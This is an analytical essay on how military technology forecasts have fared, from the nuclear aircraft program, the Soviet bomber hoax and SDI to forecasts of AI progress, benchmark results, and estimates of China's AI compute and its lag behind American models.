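In 1957 the nuclear aircraft's first flight was expected to be about as many years away as its engine had been in 1950. Studies in the late 1940s had concluded that nuclear flight was technically feasible, the kind of claim Marshall and Meckling distrusted. The claim may well have been true, but the Air Force could not judge from it whether the aircraft would be better than a B-52 with a tanker.

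Officials kept changing the aim of the nuclear-powered aircraft program. GAO counted eight phases between April 1952 and March 1961. Officials first wanted a flight demonstration, then research on components, then a bomber that could dash at supersonic speed, and later a slower aircraft to carry missiles on airborne alert. The program finished an $8 million hangar and test building in Idaho in 1959 but used it only for incidental storage. In Georgia, the Air Force spent $400,000 on an unfinished road and two bridges to a laboratory it never built.

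Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, reviewed the program in July 1959, when it had cost about $900 million. He found that only a small share had gone into developing a high-performance reactor, on which everything else depended. Most had gone into materials that could "fly soonest", turbine machinery, buildings, and tests of how tires and oil stood up to radiation. Other reviewers had warned for years that the schedule was unrealistic. In 1955 an Air Force advisory committee approved the objectives but said the dates might slip by three to five years.

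### The Soviet bomber that nobody had built

On December 1, 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) published what it called the first account of a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber, with engineering sketches. The article said the aircraft was being flight-tested near Moscow. N.Z. Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber* reported that the chairman of the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee promptly said Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted for an American one. Time reported that the Pentagon was skeptical.

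Eisenhower told reporters on December 10 that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the story. He was right. The story was based on a real aircraft, a conventional bomber that the West called Bounder, which had not yet flown. Garthoff (2016) thinks somebody leaked secret information about Bounder and invented the rest to win support for the American program.

The intelligence agencies had little evidence against the story. In November 1957 they had reported no positive evidence of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft but estimated that it was probably under way. On December 23, 1958, two weeks after Eisenhower's denial, Air Force intelligence wrote in a dissent that a Soviet nuclear propulsion system "could now be undergoing flight tests". Garthoff found that estimates of the Soviet program followed American doubts about the American program more closely than they followed the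 scant evidence from the Soviet Union.

Aviation Week now calls its story an elaborate hoax and believes it helped extend American funding for a few more years. The effect was probably modest. The Pentagon had refused to pay for flight tests in the budget review that ended on November 27, four days before the article came out, and it did not reverse that decision. The article may have made outright cancellation harder. Spending after York's review came to roughly $140 million, so even if the hoax caused all the spending in those last two years, most of the money had already been spent.

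An American test encouraged the Soviet program to develop nuclear-powered aircraft. Soviet intelligence learned of a B-36 flight in December 1955 and judged the shielding test a success, and Soviet scientists who had been working on the idea at low priority got more support. In the summer of 1961 they flew a bomber carrying a reactor that, like the American one, did not drive the engines. They had the same problem with shielding as the Americans, and Soviet leaders cancelled the work that year.

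Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear-powered aircraft program in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility. That November, the Soviet defense minister proposed spreading a false story that Soviet engineers had built a nuclear-powered Bounder bomber. Nobody seems to have acted on the proposal, which came too late to prolong the American program.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

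From the 1970s, American intelligence also worried about future Soviet laser or particle-beam weapons. The Air Force was again the most alarmed, and the worry contributed to American spending on similar research. According to Garthoff, Americans who visited a suspected weapons center in 1992 learned that it had been studying a nuclear-powered rocket for a mission to Mars.

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He admitted the work might take until the end of the century or longer. A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, judged the technology promising enough for a large research effort, and the administration planned to spend about $26 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in its first five years.

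In 1985 Paul Nitze, then an adviser on arms control, set two tests for any missile defense system. It had to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles an enemy would need to overcome it. The second test was especially hard to pass because an enemy could add decoys cheaply.

Some forecasts that a weapon was feasible came from people who stood to gain from them. Teller's laboratory at Livermore, California, was working on a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays. In December 1983 Teller wrote to the President's science adviser that this work was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at the laboratory, thought the claim far too optimistic and drafted a correction, but the director would not let him send it. Later tests cast doubt on the brightness measurements behind the claim,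 and the laser never became a weapon.

Software was another obstacle. The Pentagon had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, its machine intelligence program, the same year as SDI. But in 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the control programs trustworthy. The programs would have to work the first time they were used in a war, and no test could reproduce those conditions.

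In April 1987, a study group of the American Physical Society found that beam weapons had progressed too little for anyone to judge whether they would work for missile defense. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group, which had access to classified work. The group concluded that every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered. Even in the best case, the group expected that it would take a decade or more of intensive research to judge whether such weapons would work.

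The review has held up well. The Pentagon was already turning to small rockets that would collide with missiles, and it dropped the space-based version of those too. It had spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993, when the Clinton administration closed the program's office and shifted funding toward defenses against shorter-range missiles. The research led to a later version of the Patriot interceptor, a much smaller weapon than the one Reagan had described.

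### What the Soviet Union did about it

Soviet documents opened after 1991 give little support to the claim, often made by admirers of SDI, that the program drew the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. In 1985 Soviet leaders approved a large package of research on missile defense and space weapons, but design bureaus had already been promoting many of the projects. In May 1987 a Soviet rocket launched a mock-up of a laser battle station whose design dated from the 1970s, but the mock-up failed to reach orbit.

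Soviet scientific advisers had argued that countermeasures would be much cheaper than a matching defense. Pavel Podvig, who has studied the papers of a Communist Party arms policy official, concludes that Moscow soon concentrated on better missiles and weapons against satellites. By his account, SDI made arms control harder. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts unless the United States confined SDI to the laboratory. Four months later he dropped that condition for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The program may still have strengthened his belief that the Soviet economy was falling behind, though that effect is harder to trace in official decrees.

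### Spending a little to learn first

In a paper published alongside Marshall and Meckling's, RAND economist Burton Klein argued that if early estimates are this poor, officials should fund several designs at low cost instead of committing to one that exists only on paper. They should test the uncertain parts early, keep the requirements loose, and delay large purchases until they have the results.

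A made-up example shows what the extra designs are worth. Two firms each promise a fleet of aircraft for $1 billion, and each design is equally likely to end up costing one, two or three times that. An Air Force that picks a firm now will pay $2 billion on average. Suppose it pays for both prototypes instead, learns the real costs, and buys the cheaper design. The chance that at least one costs $1 billion is 5 in 9, and the chance that both cost $3 billion is 1 in 9, so the average price in billions is

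$$\frac{5}{9}(1) + \frac{3}{9}(2) + \frac{1}{9}(3) \approx 1.56$$

Paying for a second prototype and waiting for the results is worthwhile if it costs less than about $440 million.

The calculation assumes that the two designs fail for different reasons. The nuclear aircraft program also paid for two designs, but both needed a hotter reactor to lift a heavy shield, so the second design did little to reduce the risk of failure.

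The Air Force followed this advice when it bought a lightweight fighter in the 1970s. It paid General Dynamics and Northrop just under $40 million each to build prototypes, flew them against each other, and chose the F-16 in January 1975. The Navy had the losing design developed into the F/A-18. A decade earlier, the Pentagon had done the opposite with the C-5 transport. It signed one contract for development and production before the aircraft existed. Congress learned in 1968 that the cost had risen by about $2 billion, and the Air Force bought 81 aircraft instead of the planned 120. Cargo aircraft had been the safest class in the RAND figures, but the C-5 was a much bigger technical step than earlier transports had been.

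Waiting is sometimes too risky. The Air Force built Atlas factories and launch sites while test missiles were still blowing up. It also paid for a second missile, Titan, and for alternative engines and guidance, so it combined haste with Klein's approach of pursuing several options. This was expensive, and the Air Force retired Atlas by 1965. But in 1954 American officials did not know how far the Soviet Union had got, and a late American ICBM might have been a disaster.

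After Sputnik the Navy brought Polaris forward by years, accepting a first version with a range of 1,200 miles instead of the 1,500 it wanted. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Haste was easier to justify for Polaris than for most weapons, because its value did not depend on the estimate of Soviet ICBMs. There was no similar reason to rush the nuclear aircraft once ordinary bombers could refuel in the air and ICBMs were nearly ready.

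### Estimates in the 2020s

American weapons still cost more than estimated. In July 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for Sentinel, the ICBM due to replace Minuteman, from $77.7 billion to $140.9 billion after allowing for inflation. The new figure is 1.8 times the old one, about the ratio RAND found for weapons that needed medium technical advances in the 1950s. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and command system, which planners had hoped largely to reuse, and little came from the missile.

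In June 2025 Congress's auditors reported that the combined cost estimate for 30 major weapons programs had grown by $49 billion in a year, with the Sentinel missile program accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Programs that had not yet delivered anything were expected to take almost 12 years from their start to provide a first usable capability.

In November 2025 the Navy cancelled all but the first two of its Constellation frigates. It had chosen an existing European design to reduce risk, then changed so much of it that little of the original remained, and started building before the drawings were finished. The lead ship was about three years late.

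Plans for missile defense in space have also returned. In May 2025 President Trump said that a national system called Golden Dome would cost about $175 billion and be working before January 2029. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a set of space-based interceptors able to stop only one or two ICBMs would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

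## How forecasts of military computing and AI have fared

When researchers scored large sets of old forecasts, those about computers were the most accurate. Forecasts of machine intelligence are an exception. From the 1950s to the 1980s forecasters usually expected it decades too early, and since about 2020 they have often expected it too late.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

In the second round of the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was too vague, so in the third round they asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the last round they specified that "comprehend" meant only responding to questions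 printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed to 1984–2000.

Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can help a panel agree. But the reworded question was also easier, because anyone can check a test score, and a machine can score high on a test without becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth.

A score of 150 is still hard to reach. Most modern tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 150 is 3.3 standard deviations above average. About one person in 2,300 scores that high.

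The date when a machine reached an IQ of 150 depends on the test. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. The same program could not see diagrams at the time, and it could not work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on an online test of visual puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, and about 116 on similar puzzles that had never been on the internet. The Norwegian test stops at 145, so it cannot show a score of 150. A fair date for meeting the whole forecast is between 2023 and 2026.

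The panel's median was therefore at least 33 years too early. The panels' 90 percent dates were typically 1.8 times as far in the future as their even-chance dates, which here gives about 2011 (1964 + 1.8 × 26), still too early. The third-round range ran to 2025 and included the year of the verbal score, but the last round's narrower range excluded it. Dalkey and Brown later found the same effect in experiments, where feedback made groups agree more than their accuracy justified.

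Forecasts of simpler computer skills were also too early. Bauman counts automatic translation among the study's successes, but Gordon and Helmer described a 1984 in which translating machines were a normal part of world communication, and the first free translation service on the web did not open until 1997. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

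Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts and found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people now exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and many of them had learned caution from the earlier failures.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Optimism returned in the early 1980s, this time about expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists in a narrow field. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, sent Congress its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes the plan's suggestion that the military might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. Supporters also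 pointed to Japan, whose government had begun a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. That project ended in 1992 far short of its aim, so a rival's announced goals had again made it seem more threatening than its results justified.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative over ten years, according to the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002). Its managers pictured the program as a pyramid, with methods for making chips at the bottom, then computers with many processors working in parallel, then software for vision, speech and expert reasoning. At the top were three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for commanders.

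The managers chose the applications partly to interest the armed services, and set technical goals to suit those applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a computer was to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

AI projects had been missing their goals since the early 1960s. War on the Rocks reports that the program's founders blamed a lack of computing power, which parallel processors would now supply. They were largely right about the cause, but the pyramid made the schedule fragile. In the Navy's scoring example from 1967, four teams tried different approaches and only one had to succeed. In a pyramid every layer has to succeed. If each of four layers has a 70 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four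 are is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

Martin Marietta built an eight-wheeled prototype land vehicle for $900,000, with a video camera, a laser that measured distances, and infrared detectors for driving in the dark. *Computer Intelligence*, an article from the mid-1980s, reported that it traveled at 3 miles an hour and that researchers hoped to reach about 40. Time reported a goal of 25 miles an hour by the 1990s. These may be the same goal, since 25 miles an hour is 40 kilometers an hour. The prototype mistook shadows for logs and got confused at intersections.

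DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle went faster on roads as testing continued, but in 1987 engineers from Hughes Aircraft got it to travel only about 600 meters across open country, at 2 miles an hour. DARPA ended the project soon afterward. In 2005 a car from Stanford University won a DARPA race by driving itself 132 miles through the desert at an average of 19 miles an hour, along a route that the organizers had marked out in advance.

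The vehicle's designers underestimated how much computing vision would take. Time's article put the requirement at nearly 10 billion instructions a second, about ten times what supercomputers of the day could do. A chip that Nvidia sold for self-driving cars in the early 2020s performs 254 trillion simple operations a second, about 25,000 times as many. Suppose computing power at a given price doubles every $T$ years, and a forecaster underestimates the requirement by a factor of $r$. The technology will then arrive late by

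$$T \log_2 r$$

years. With $T = 2$ and $r = 25{,}000$, the delay is 29 years. The comparison is rough, because an operation on the new chip does less than an instruction on the old computers, and a car in traffic has more to notice than a vehicle crossing a field. But even if the true factor was only 1,000, the delay would be 20 years.

**The pilot's assistant.** Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas built expert systems to monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats and suggest tactics. They demonstrated the systems in simulators, but none entered service on a combat aircraft. The Army flew an experimental successor on an Apache helicopter in the late 1990s.

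The Navy did put a battle management program to work at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii. When a ship became unavailable, the program helped staff find a replacement and showed how moving that ship would affect other plans. This was the least ambitious of the three applications. The information the program needed was already in Navy computers, and an officer could check each suggestion before anyone acted on it.

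The best-known result was a logistics tool that was not among the three showcase projects. In 1990 and 1991, American staff had to move an army to Saudi Arabia for the war against Iraq. DARPA-funded researchers quickly built DART, a program that let planners revise transport schedules and find bottlenecks in hours instead of days. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid its 30 years of spending on AI. The agency was judging its own spending, and DART was far from the machine intelligence it had described to Congress. DART is still good evidence that the research had military value, though in logistics, which was not the main focus of the 1983 plan.

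The lower layers of the pyramid also did better than the top. In 1996 a parallel computer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory passed a trillion calculations a second. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling dictation software with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words for ordinary personal computers. This met the office speech goal a few years after the program ended.

### Forecasts since 2016

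In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Their median date for human-level AI was 2056, according to AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. They did fairly well on nearer milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six that they expected too early and six too late. Only one milestone, mastering the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 percent range. They had been nearly sure AI would do it sooner.

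Forecasters in 2022 did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that year for 169 people. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate answers in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

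| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

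The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives a chance of 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but the experts' lead is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent.

On the climate questions, experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general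 optimism about their own subjects.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant in either group did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and views about catastrophe by 2100, so a planner can't use a good short-term record to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

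Checking forecasts against events is becoming routine. AI Digest now surveys forecasters about the coming year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 2025 answers with what happened. In 1989, CIA analysts recommended the same kind of check for estimates of Soviet forces.

AI models have also begun to compete as forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model on the institute's test in late 2025. By July 2026, several models were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human answers come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would have done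 on later questions. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The result shows that models have probably caught up with a human score from 2024, and only on questions whose outcomes are known soon enough to score.

### Why forecasts went from too early to too late

One reason is the kind of overcorrection that Wohlstetter saw in estimates of Soviet missiles. Forecasters who had watched AI disappoint for decades had good grounds for doubting the next promise. A generalist who looked up the history of AI forecasts in 2022 would have found that most had been premature.

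Progress also sped up because companies spent more, buying more chips as well as better ones. From about 2010 to the early 2020s, the computing used to train the largest models doubled roughly every six months, which changes $T$ in the delay formula from 2 years to 0.5. At that rate, the 25,000-fold shortfall takes about 7 years to close instead of 29. A forecaster who correctly judged how much computing a task needed, but assumed the old rate, would have predicted a date about 22 years too late. Better training methods shortened the wait further.

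The questions had also changed, from DARPA's 1983 goals for machines that had to work in the physical world to tournament questions about AI that mostly concerned written tests. Developers can aim their work at a published test, just as the Navy could pay for hotter turbines. Forecasts about self-driving vehicles were still too early. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. So the switch from forecasts that were too early to forecasts that were too late applies mainly to what AI can do on a computer, and is part of the wider gap between information technologies and physical ones.

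### From 1 percent to 100 in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that a new model had scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said there that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. In November, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent.

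Both results came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Analysis* explains that the adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. This is arguably fair, since products such as ChatGPT may do the same, but comparing the score with those of older models that ran without the adapter is misleading. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent.

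A forecast in March that this family of models would pass 90 percent by November would have been right on the adapted setup and wrong on the standard one. As with the 1964 question about IQ tests, whether the forecast counts as correct depends on its wording. The improvement was enormous on both setups, and earlier scores could not have revealed it, because results near zero look flat until they rise. An agency that reviewed AI once a year, as the intelligence agencies reviewed Soviet forces, could have reported in March that models failed the test almost completely and had no chance to correct itself before they mastered it.

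### Benchmark scores and useful work

The same model can be nearly perfect on one test and middling on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Latent Space. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done on an ordinary computer desktop, taking about 40 minutes per task. It scored about 58 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long, untidy jobs that a programmer would do by typing commands.

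Its lead over other models also depends on the test. MindStudio reports that on Terminal-Bench it beat OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol by about 21 points but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only 2. On OSWorld 2.0 it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points, and the larger gain was in speed, because the older model took about 75 minutes per task. A buyer therefore can't assume that a lead on one test will carry over to a different job.

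This is the work of one organization, Epoch, which both wrote the standard and did the grading. The models also scored high enough that many employers would find their work useful. But two models with nearly equal benchmark results differed by 17 points, so a buyer can't tell from a benchmark which model will do a particular job better, let alone when a model will do it well enough.

Military use is further away again. Suppose a system makes the right choice 99 percent of the time, which would be an excellent test score, and a mission needs 100 right choices in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the mission is

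$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A military AI system is more likely to succeed if a person has time to catch its errors, but an enemy can make it less likely to succeed. Benchmark questions stay fixed while models answer them, whereas an enemy who learns that a vehicle confuses shadows with logs will arrange more shadows. The service also has to get the system approved for secret networks, connect it to existing weapons, and train people to use it.

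The lag between a technical demonstration and military use varies widely. In 2015 programs overtook a trained person on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and by that December its software was in use in the Middle East. This took less than three years, far less than a new bomber takes, because the drones and their cameras already existed and analysts could check what the software marked. But 20 years after Stanford's driverless car crossed the desert in 2005, the US Army still had no autonomous combat vehicle in regular service. Forecasters of military AI have to estimate the lag separately for each use, starting with whether it needs new hardware and whether a person can catch the machine's mistakes in time.

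## What the record implies for assessing a rival's military AI

American officials now ask the same questions about China that their predecessors asked about the Soviet Union, namely what it can build, what it has fielded, and what it will have by the time equipment the United States orders today is delivered. They have better evidence about what China can build than the missile analysts of 1960 had about Soviet industry, but their evidence about what Chinese forces have fielded may be worse.

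### How many months behind

The usual measure is lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14. In mid-2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cited assessments that put openly released Chinese models three to six months behind. In late November the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead at nine months. But Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's yearly AI Index found the two countries' best models only 2.7 percent apart in performance.

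A small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, because all the leading models score near the top on older tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, showed this in a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro published on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek's reported results put V4 about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind.

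| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles with unpublished answers (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combined its tests with a method from psychology that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

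$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were $3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$ times as high. On a task where V4 has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. The eight-month figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, though it depends on the method. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. An analyst can measure the lag from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or between smooth lines drawn through both countries' models, and will get different results,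 as the blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Carlos Perez, a security researcher interviewed by The Cipher Brief, points out that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American companies keep unreleased models too.

### Counting data centers

Analysts can count data centers from above, much as they counted missile silos. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. AI chips give off a great deal of heat, so they counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much power the buildings could use. Water vapor over the cooling towers and blurred colors around the fans showed which buildings were running. They then used estimates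 of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

They estimated that Horinger's running buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, in Tennessee, has about 1,112,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of the Tennessee site's capacity, with a range of 3 to 13 percent if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted.

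The images show a site's power use better than its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power use at 170 megawatts, 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946. Its computing capacity is a smaller share, 7 percent, only because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt, and analysts have to learn that from company documents and sales estimates.

Data center construction gives about as much warning as Soviet launch sites did in 1961. Horinger's buildings took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, and a similar Huawei building elsewhere took about 550 days. Only one new building was going up at Horinger in August 2026, so Epoch AI could project 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028 with some confidence, though it had to guess which chips Huawei would install.

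Besides using sites inside China, Chinese companies rent computing abroad. In 2026 they rented about 1 million H100-equivalents, twelve times Horinger's capacity, according to a South China Morning Post report that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarizes. The report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but by Parekh's account Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to cut off Chinese access to rented and smuggled chips and to stop the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. The forecast may therefore already be out of date, and the threat it described may have helped prompt those restrictions.

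American decisions also affect how many chips China can buy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if Washington let three million of Nvidia's H200 chips go to China in 2026, they would add more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but as of mid-2026 Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was steering its companies toward Chinese chips.

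Company announcements are a poor substitute for satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements conflicted with the visible activity at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. But images can't show what a data center is for, as they can with a missile silo, because it may serve shoppers, engineers or generals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know whom a data center serves unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Analysts had a similar problem with the launch sites near Tallinn, which they could see clearly but whose purpose they argued about for seven years.

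### What the images leave out

A count of chips is a poorer guide to AI capability than a count of launchers was to missile forces, because better training methods can substitute for chips. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

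The analysts who made those estimates misjudged a firm in San Francisco, even though they speak the companies' language and can meet their engineers at conferences. A developer's openness may matter more than its nationality, though. In its data on models through 2025, Epoch AI labels its compute figure for DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, "confident" and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative".

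Kaplan's number also changes what the 7 percent means. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ simple operations a second. If a training run got 30 percent of that, $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 1.6 \times 10^{20}} \approx 2.1 \text{ million seconds}$$

or about 24 days, and twice as long with more precise arithmetic. The calculation treats the separate buildings as one machine, which is generous. Even so, a site with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity seems large enough to train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claudes. Fewer chips would hurt China more in other ways. Its labs could run fewer experiments to find better methods, and its companies and armed forces could run fewer copies of the finished model. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

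A model can also improve a great deal without any new construction for satellites to detect. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the three were almost equally good at that task. After a second stage, in which models practice solving problems, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 about 142 and o3 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

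Military use is even harder to see. Chinese units publish some of their contracts, and in 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University used 343 of them to estimate that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. These records miss secret purchases, and a contract for a system doesn't show that soldiers use it. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek's models now help to modernize Chinese military health care. That is real adoption, but a planner can learn little from it about AI in drones.

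Official statements mix up the same questions that confused the Senate in 1960. On March 18, 2026, the American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. The first claim is about capability and the second about intention, and neither measures what China has fielded. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, states that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. That is a judgment about risk, and a new estimate of Chinese forces would not change it much.

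### The argument over an AI race

In 2022 Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly thinks a rival is ahead. They cite the missile gap and the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash effort in June 1942. The American sprint cost 0.4 percent of GDP in 1944 and produced secrets that Soviet spies could steal. Belfield and Ruhl think such mistakes are especially likely with AI. The engineer Missy Cummings has argued that a country can easily fake progress in AI and others may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't work.

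Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified, and that the scientists of 1942 were right to act on what they knew. This weakens their case for better intelligence as the remedy. Physicists began pressing Washington in 1939, and no spy could then have reported a decision that Hitler did not make until 1942. Belfield and Ruhl's evidence that talk of an "AI gap" was overblown is also out of date. In 2022 they cited American dominance of high-impact research, but by 2026 China produced 41 percent of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Officials who learned from the missile gap to distrust high estimates then underestimated Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s.

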